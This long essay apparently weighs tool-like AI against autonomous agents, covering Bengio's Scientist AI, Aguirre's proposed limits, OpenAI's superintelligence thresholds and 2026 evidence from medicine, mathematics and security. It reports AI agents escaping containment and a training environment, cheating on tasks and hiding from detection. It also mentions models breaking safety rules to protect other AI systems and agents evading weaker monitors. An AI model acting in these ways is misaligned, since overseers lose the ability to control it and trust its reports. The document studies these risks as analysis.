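All this is a good reason to discount the confidence of people who profit from being believed, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Promoters of British railways in the 1840s made wild promises and ruined many investors, yet the railways still transformed the country. Warnings of extinction also attract attention and donations, so anyone who dismisses hopeful predictions on these grounds should be ready to dismiss fearful ones too.

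Belsunces Gonçalves also treated AGI as a technology that no one had shown to be technically feasible, and that part of the case has largely failed. His own theory helps explain why, since he says these fictions can attract the money to build a technology and so help bring it into existence. But that money can produce a capable machine without producing the benefits its makers predicted.

The charge that nobody can check the promises is true of only some of them. OpenAI's promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity has no date and no measure of success. By contrast, Amodei's ten-year forecast for cancer could be proved false, although people may argue about when the ten years began.

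## The case for seeking the benefits without an independent mind

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists often needed months of laboratory work to find a single shape. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared a Nobel Prize for the program in 2024. AlphaFold cannot plan an experiment or discuss its results, and it has no aims.

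Some people think that systems like this, or broader ones that people keep within limits, could provide most of what humanity wants from AI. If they are right, Amodei's list of cures is a much weaker argument for building an independent mind than it seems, because most of those cures would be possible without one.

### What an independent mind would add

The medicine designer had a 70% chance of saving 200,000 lives and a 5% chance of killing a million people, which gave it an expected value of 90,000 lives. Suppose the laboratory could instead build a tool that predicts which molecules will work and leaves everything else to the chemists. The tool is less effective and would save only 150,000 lives if it worked. But it takes no actions of its own, so the chance of the accident falls to 0.5%. Its expected value is

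0.70 × 150,000 − 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 100,000.

With these invented figures, the tool is the better choice by 10,000 lives, although it cures fewer people. The independent designer would be the better choice only if the tool would save fewer than about 136,000 lives, or 68% of what the designer could save. The case for tools therefore depends on how much of the benefit they can deliver and how much safer they are.

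The share they can deliver probably varies from one medical goal to another, as these examples illustrate:

| Medical goal | What a specialised system could deliver | What only an autonomous general system could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new drug for malaria, whose cause is known | Protein shapes, candidate molecules, predicted side effects | Mainly speed, since laboratory work would not wait for people |
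| Diagnosis in a district with no doctor | A reading of a scan or blood test for a nurse to act on | Care over many months, including problems nobody asked about |
| A treatment for Alzheimer's disease, whose cause is disputed | Predictions from each theory, and the experiment that best separates them | Thousands of lines of research without human supervisors, some in fields nobody thought relevant |
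| Containing a new pandemic | A vaccine design and forecasts of the spread | Management of factories, trials and deliveries all at once |

An autonomous system would add the least for malaria and perhaps the most for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers may be asking the wrong questions. In a pandemic, it would add a lot only if governments gave it authority over the vaccine factories, which would also let it shut them all down.

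### A scientist with no aims

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI. He now thinks companies are using those methods to build dangerous systems called agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it.

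The system has two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The other uses the weighted theories to work out how probable an answer is. If a chemist asked how likely a certain molecule is to slow Alzheimer's disease, the system would return a probability, say 4%, with an explanation, but it would not order the molecule or book a laboratory.

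The Scientist AI could still help plan research. Two theories of the disease might be equally likely at first. If a positive result from an experiment has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, either result will make one theory nine times as likely as the other. If both theories predict the same result, the experiment won't help anyone choose between them. The Scientist AI would look for experiments that distinguish between theories, people would carry them out, and the results would go back into the data.

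Bengio and colleagues think that people could lose control of an AI system only if it had intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the system's actions to giving probabilities.

Removing the goals is difficult because current training methods may introduce them by accident. Language models learn by predicting what people write, so they may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, which did not help the user. Developers then reward models for answers that people like, which are not always true.

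*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid both problems. If a company claims on its website that its drug is safe, the training data records only that the company made the claim. The system has to explain why, and one possible explanation is that the company is lying. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. Otherwise a system might score well by forecasting that a sound bank will fail, since frightened customers could withdraw their money and make the forecast come true.

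The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would push it to do so. This addresses MIRI's worry that training produces goals nobody chose, but the proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among all the possible ones, which MIRI might well dispute. The proof does not cover ordinary mistakes or misuse. The paper also sets out what the relabelling of claims must achieve but does not give a finished method for doing it.

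Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, which is very little by the standards of the AI industry.

Bengio and colleagues expect some companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using the Scientist AI to check agents' actions. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for instance, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the agent could install the patch only if that chance was low enough. The Scientist AI has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may evade its checks, so this proposal still needs a very powerful intelligence, though not an independent one.

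### One combination to avoid

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, would allow some agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and thinks the worst dangers come from all three together. He calls systems that lack this full combination "Tool AI". A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that only answers questions can be general and intelligent if it stays passive, and a personal assistant can be general and autonomous if it is not too capable. Tool AI can still hurt people, but Aguirre compares the difference between it and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

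Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a leading general model of 2023, and people have only begun to use what general models can already do. Aguirre would also rather give the world's millions of human experts better tools than replace them with digital geniuses. He concedes that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

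He also argues that people can build AGI later if they find a safe way to do it, but may not be able to undo a mistake. This is a good argument for waiting, but his further claim that almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards is not true of people who are already old or ill.

To discourage the dangerous combination, Aguirre would make developers pay for any harm done by a system with all three properties, even if they had been careful. Developers of narrower, weaker or more passive systems would face more ordinary rules. He would also cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, and its running speed at 10^20 operations a second.

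A fixed cap on computation would soon become less effective. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after five years a developer could stay within the cap and match a system that would originally have needed almost 100 times the computation the cap allows. Aguirre acknowledges that regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or start measuring ability directly.

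### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published a less restrictive proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want AI companies to agree on limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

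Their reason is that even if people aligned AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Aguirre similarly asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times as fast as they do. The employees might be loyal, but the boss could not follow what they were doing.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next word equals a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. A shared measure would be useful, but perplexity is a poor measure of independence. A Scientist AI with no aims might have a better score than a model that is running a business.

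The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one did not. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, calls the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits".

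That is a little harsh. OpenAI reports that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". But if the limit rises whenever developers become more confident, someone other than the developers has to judge whether that confidence is justified.

Many people want that judgement to come before anyone builds superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published in October, calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute had counted more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also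 names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories.

The signatories accept in the preamble that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", but distinguish these tools from systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Taken literally, the prohibition would allow an autonomous general system at about human level, which Aguirre would also prohibit. In a poll reported in a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until somebody had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

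### Why people may build agents anyway

Even if tools could deliver most of the benefits, buyers might not choose them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that models can now operate computers and carry out research projects, and are a rapidly growing part of the economy. A company with a faulty program would rather have it fixed than learn the probability that a certain repair would work. Human checking is also slow. If an agent finishes a task in ten minutes and a person then takes an hour to check it, the agent could do seven times as much work unchecked. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems.

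An hour lost to checking matters less in medicine, where trials take years. Agents can also be expensive when they go wrong. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Aguirre's liability rules would make developers pay for such damage, so an agent's price would be closer to its real cost.

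A more awkward problem is that a good predictor can be turned into an agent with little extra work. Somebody could ask it what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, have another program carry out the answer, feed back the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this method themselves, and their safety proof does not rule it out. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubts that AI can remain a "mere tool".

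Bengio and colleagues reply that the goals would then be in ordinary code, where people could inspect them, and that a second copy of the predictor could check each step. These safeguards would help a careful developer but would not stop a thief who copied the model and removed the checks. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system would also need good security and laws against misuse.

Rivals would also have to agree to any limits. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The two companies seem to share some worries, but a voluntary delay at one does not bind the other. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce a common limit because only one firm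 makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips. He also thinks at least China and the United States would each have to decide that superintelligence was against its own interests.

Countries should find it easier to agree not to build AGI if tools offer nearly the same benefits. If tools can cure most diseases, a country that gives up AGI can still have the cures. But if only AGI can cure them, every country that signs has a strong reason to cheat. Military advantage would be a reason to cheat in either case, so good tools would reduce the incentive but not remove it.

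Some benefits may also need a system that chooses what to investigate. A machine that only answers questions would have led biologists to edit genes with CRISPR sooner only if somebody had asked it the right question. A Scientist AI could partly make up for this by proposing experiments, but people would still have to choose the subject. Bengio and colleagues also say that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. In that case, non-agentic AI would be a safer way to prepare for an independent mind rather than a permanent substitute for one.

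### How to tell whether the difference is large

The most direct test would give a group of scientists a powerful predictor, give a group of autonomous agents the same amount of computing, and have both work on the same unsolved medical problems. If the scientists found nearly as many promising treatments as the agents, the difference in benefit would be small, at least for systems of that ability. The difference would be large if the agents kept finding useful lines of research that the scientists had overlooked.

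Laboratories that already use agents could gather evidence more easily by recording how often people change what the agents propose. If reviewers improve one proposal in five, human involvement is worth some delay. If they approve 9,999 out of 10,000 unchanged and the results are good, human involvement mostly adds delay, and laboratories will probably drop it under competitive pressure. Aguirre expects roughly this outcome, with the human role shrinking to clicking "yes, go ahead".

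It would also help to know how long each stage of development takes. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for testing and approval. A tool that halves the discovery time cuts the total to nine years, and an agent that makes discovery instantaneous cuts it to eight. The agent saves only one year more than the tool unless it can also shorten testing. Better simulations might do this, but a predictor could supply those too.

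The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that breadth may matter more than independence. General systems working under human direction helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which a program as narrow as AlphaFold could not have done. Human direction may not remain useful, as it did not in chess, so researchers would need to compare directed and independent systems again with each new generation.

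## How much good more intelligence has done so far

Optimists think a shortage of intelligence limits human welfare more than anything else does, while people who stress institutions think most of the delay has other causes. By the end of 2026, AI had done enough difficult intellectual work to provide some evidence. It had changed mathematics a great deal and medicine much less, probably because medicine has more steps that thinking cannot shorten.

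### When one step becomes instant

Suppose, for illustration, that a new medicine takes 12 years to reach patients, with 3 spent on design and 9 on trials and approval. If AI could design it instantly, the total would fall by a quarter, to 9 years. An AI that designed medicines only ten times as fast as people do would already cut it to 9.3 years. Going from there to instant design would save less than four months, however much intelligence it took.

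The trials are the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, so they limit the gain from speeding up the other steps. If AI also cut trials and approval from 9 years to 6, the total would fall to 6 years, making the process twice as fast as it was originally. Cutting them to 3 years would make it four times as fast.

Better design could also yield more medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. Putting a drug through every stage of trials takes about a decade and more than $1 billion on average, and about 90% of candidates don't make it through, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026). At that rate, a company has to test about ten candidates to get one medicine. If one in five AI-designed candidates succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines.

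### Weak links in a whole economy

The weak links that Jones expects to delay economic growth are bottlenecks of the same kind. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. If σ is close to 0, extra bricklayers are no use without roofers. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

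Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, making all software tasks infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines doing half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output would rise by a little under a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by half, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

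The low figures therefore depend heavily on σ, which economists have had to estimate from economies in which machines could not do most mental work. The formula also assumes that no one changes jobs. If displaced programmers retrained as nurses or electricians, output would rise further.

Forecasts of growth vary just as widely. In 2024, before AI could work alone for hours at a time, the economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known low estimate. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do within ten years, about a twentieth, by the saving on that work, about a seventh, and got less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures that same year and got 0.7 points.

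Jones and Tonetti's model also includes the effect of automation on research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, incomes in the model are only 13% higher in 2060 than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the model's incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the faster scenario is too slow, because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

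| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI takes over a small share of work within ten years | Less than 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Different figures for AI's effects | 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | Machines improve at their historical pace | Economic growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
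| Jones and Tonetti, faster scenario | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | Economic growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier | Economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. Economists can expect slow growth without thinking AI is weak. Jones, for example, accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

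One possible weak link is people's ability to check machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, will hold back growth. If so, AI should make the most difference where a computer can do the checking.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need patients or factories, and a computer can check a finished proof, so if intelligence alone is enough for progress in any field, it should be enough in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of several major results in the autumn of 2026.

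On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first solution is an efficient method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that contains enough protein. The number of arithmetic steps the method needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The second solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

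Ten days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

In October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) added in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof built on.

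These results are strong evidence that more intelligence helps a great deal where thinking is the bottleneck. But they have not yet done people much practical good. Companies already solve enormous linear programs quickly with older methods, and knowing about exotic spheres has not made anyone healthier. Uses may come later, as they did for prime numbers, which had few practical applications until the 1970s, when cryptographers began using them to protect messages.

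### Medicine

By October 2026, the FDA, the American drug regulator, had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI drug pipeline tracker*, 2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, versus 11% to 13% on a placebo. Previously, only injected drugs had reached such rates (AJMC, 2026). Zasocitinib also did better than a rival pill in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026).

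People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as a success for AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, the company that discovered it, used machine learning alongside physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and targeted a protein that researchers already knew about. Nimbus's head of research has said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Even instant discovery would not have shortened the roughly seven years between identifying the compound and the FDA's decision.

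Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test of machine discovery. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find both the protein to block and the molecule to block it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked that protein to the disease before. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. A trial this small can easily give misleading results. A larger one, with about 320 patients, is due to report its main results around October 2029.

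Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions one for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that did not get past an early trial.

AI-discovered drugs have a mixed record overall. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. In Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40% succeeded, about the same as other drugs. Perhaps AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not at identifying which biological process a drug should change.

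ProMarket concludes that AI has made almost no difference to the failures that account for most of the cost of drugs. This may understate AI's benefit. If 85% of AI-designed candidates pass Phase 1, 34 of every 100 would pass both Phases 1 and 2, compared with 20 of every 100 ordinary candidates. However, the FDA estimates that about 70% of ordinary candidates pass Phase 1. At that rate, 28 of every 100 would pass both phases, and AI's advantage would be much smaller. A sample of two dozen molecules is also too small to settle the question.

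Clinical trials already under way will provide more evidence. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. The lack of approved drugs is still only weak evidence against AI's usefulness in drug discovery, because a molecule that AI designed in 2023 would hardly have had time to finish its trials.

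### The American economy

If AI were already transforming the economy, people should be producing much more per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in American output per hour at 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 2.1%. Annual growth has averaged 2.2% since 1947. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle.

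The period over which productivity improved begins three years before ChatGPT, so the improvement can't simply be credited to AI. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that the quarterly figures are volatile and that economists still expect the large gains from AI spending to come later.

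Building AI also adds to output before anyone benefits from using it. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. A new data centre counts towards output even if its computers sit idle. But the statistics leave out benefits that nobody pays for, such as good free medical advice.

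The productivity figures cannot show how much good AI has done, but they show that explosive growth has not begun. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario starts with economic growth of 4.2% a year, but American businesses outside farming increased their output by 2.6% over the year. Manufacturers' output per hour fell slightly.

### Schools and universities

Google DeepMind hopes AI will offer teaching suited to each pupil. This is easier to test than its hopes for medicine, because a study can take weeks instead of years. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for showing whether AI causes students to learn more.

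The effects depend on how students use AI, but neither having it do their work nor using it to learn helps consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. American college students who mostly had AI draft their essays produced better ones, but lost the advantage when they later wrote without it. Students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better in tests without AI, and in some studies they were still ahead three days to a week later. Other studies found AI tutors no better than ordinary reading or online exercises. Nobody has yet shown whether the gains last longer than a week.

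Students often enjoyed working with AI more without learning more. Teachers who received AI suggestions gave more and better feedback in the same time, but in one experiment a general teaching chatbot lowered the results of weaker teachers' students.

A student's own effort is probably what limits learning. A more capable machine writes a better essay, which makes it more tempting for the student to skip the work that would have taught them something. More intelligence can therefore make learning worse unless somebody designs the tool or the lesson to prevent this. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics and an AI assistant that hurt college students' grades.

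In January 2026 the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies of AI in education, and they showed clearly that AI without guidelines harmed learning. He has now read more than 75 studies and sees "some cause for optimism" (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). But the research provides little evidence about children who have no competent teacher, and they might gain the most. Most of the new studies that Walker and colleagues found concern students in higher education.

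### Software security

AI has become very good at finding software flaws that let outsiders take control of a computer. This does both good and harm, because it helps defenders repair flaws before attackers find them, but also helps attackers break in.

By mid-November 2026 security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic (2026) in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

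AI has also found software flaws faster than people have fixed them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the list marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. So maintainers had fixed only about 4% of them, although some repairs were presumably under way. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it.

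Suppose maintainers can repair 100 flaws a week, and AI raises the number reported to them from 90 to 400. The backlog then grows by 300 a week. The extra reports still help if maintainers repair the worst flaws first. But if attackers have AI that can find the same flaws, they can exploit any that are still unrepaired.

Repair can speed up too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). But Microsoft controls its own code and can pay people to repair it, while volunteers who maintain free programs may not have the money or time.

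Attackers have benefited as well. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

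Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect this imbalance elsewhere. Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one, for example by hacking the financial system.

Developers can try to keep the useful ability and remove the harmful one. The Chinese company Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33% (The Next Web, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A model that understands programs well enough to repair them probably also knows a lot about how to break them.

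Defenders may still gain more in the end. Each program contains a limited number of flaws, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. But developers keep writing new software, and many hospitals and small firms install updates late or never.

### Which predictions have held up

The optimists were right that machines could solve problems that had defeated people for decades. We do not yet know whether they are right about medicine. Slow trials do not refute Amodei's forecast, which allowed for other factors to limit what intelligence could achieve at first. The success rate in Phase 2 trials would be more informative. If it stays near 40% while AI's understanding of biology improves greatly, a lack of intelligence is probably not the main obstacle to drug research.

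Schools, productivity and the backlog of software repairs support the view of people who stress institutions, because the benefit in each case depends on people changing what they do. Mathematics fits that view less well, because AI made rapid progress there and needed few institutions to do so. Kapoor and colleagues are also right that society's ability to withstand harm needs more attention, because attackers have adopted AI faster than many of their targets have improved their defences.

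MIRI's argument is about superintelligence, so benefits from weaker systems are not evidence against it. Most of the harm in software security came from people who used AI to attack others, so that harm is not much evidence for MIRI's argument either. It fits Nielsen's fear better, because AI that did what its users wanted gave dangerous people more power.

Someone had thought of each of these outcomes beforehand, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to list the effects of a new intelligence in advance, at least while people can still switch it off.

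The case for using AI as a tool is stronger in medicine than in security. Both zasocitinib and rentosertib came from companies that used AI without giving it independent control of their research. In security, however, attackers can use an obedient tool as easily as defenders can.

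## What encounters between unequal intelligences can and cannot show

All the evidence from 2026 concerns AI systems that people can still switch off. Nobody has yet lived alongside a created mind more capable than their own, so we can only argue from comparisons about what that would be like. Pessimists compare us to gorillas, or to the Aztecs when the Spaniards arrived. Optimists point out that very unequal partners trade and both gain. Such a comparison is useful only if the two cases are alike in whatever caused the outcome.

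### Meeting extraterrestrials

Whether it would be good for us to meet an alien civilisation is much the same question as whether a new intelligence would be good for us, and people have argued about it for longer. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complained that most writers on the subject pick one scenario that reflects their own hopes or fears. They collected a wide range of scenarios instead, and sorted them by whether humanity would end up better off, worse off or about the same. Many of these scenarios have a rough counterpart in AI:

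| Effect on humanity | Scenario with extraterrestrials | Rough counterpart with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficial | They help us end disease or avoid a catastrophe | AI designs the medicines that Amodei hopes for |
| Beneficial | They attack, we win, and we copy their technology | AI escapes, people contain it and learn to build safer systems |
| Neutral | They have no interest in us | AI works on problems of its own and leaves people alone |
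| Harmful on purpose, from selfishness | They take Earth's resources | AI seizes land and energy for its own aims |
| Harmful on purpose, without selfishness | They could support more lives with our resources than we do | AI that wants as much happiness as possible replaces us with happier minds |
| Harmful by accident | They bring a disease, or their achievements demoralise us | People lose the will to do anything that AI does better |

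An intelligence could be fair to us and still destroy us. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation universalist if it values the same things wherever they occur, whether in its own society or in ours. A universalist civilisation that wanted as many living things as possible might decide that it could fit more of them on Earth without us. This is a reason to worry about a superintelligence even if it would be impartial.

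Baum and colleagues list more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but this doesn't mean harm is likely, because the count depends on how they divide the outcomes. They give separate entries to aliens who eat, enslave and attack us, but a single entry to aliens who solve our problems, which covers hunger, poverty and disease. They themselves warn against judging likelihood from the count, and they don't estimate the probability of any outcome or the size of its effects. Their method is a good way to notice possibilities nobody had thought of, but we can't use it to predict whether an encounter would bring help or harm.

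Some arguments about aliens would be wrong for AI. One is that any aliens we meet should be much stronger than us, because humans have had radio for only about a century and other civilisations have probably existed for far longer. Another is that there is some reason to hope these aliens would be peaceful, since aggressive or fast-growing civilisations may tend to destroy themselves early. A new AI would start out weaker than humanity, which gives us time to study it, but it would not have a million-year history of learning to get along with others.

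The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Baum and colleagues quote, thinks aliens might treat us as we have treated gorillas and unfamiliar humans, and might "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us". The history of conquest is a grim precedent, but we can learn little from it about intelligence. The Spaniards who conquered Mexico were no cleverer than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses and smallpox, and software would not carry a disease like smallpox. When both sides have the same kind of brain, the weaker one can sometimes catch up. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war. People who faced a more intelligent mind might not be able to catch up by studying it.

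In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. Humanity's automatic reply says it is out of the office. Russell writes that a real message of this kind would cause pandemonium, but people had barely reacted to the prospect of superintelligent AI. In 2023, after more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, he told Will Henshall of *TIME* that "humanity returned to the office". The story is a fair complaint about complacency even if AI is nothing like an alien, as long as AI's arrival would matter as much.

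*X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, a 2025 blog post, objects that people can shape AI in ways they could never shape an alien civilisation. Russell agrees that AI is "something over which we have some say". This large difference is a reason for hope, but how much hope depends on how well developers can control the aims that training produces, and MIRI and its critics disagree about that. Soares even prefers aliens to AI, because aliens would at least have evolved as we did.

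Animal breeding is probably the closest thing to a record of people shaping other minds. People have bred dogs for well over ten thousand years, and most dogs are friendly and eager to please. But breeders had thousands of generations to correct their mistakes, and a village could always overpower a dog that turned out badly.

### Gorillas and other animals

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but as Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014), their fate now depends more on us than on them. He writes that our fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted by Scott Emmons, he defines it as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

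A species can survive depending on a more intelligent one. The mountain gorilla population has grown from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now, according to the Senckenberg natural history museum in Frankfurt. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports 1,063 from surveys up to 2018, and a conservationist there called them the only wild great apes whose numbers were increasing.

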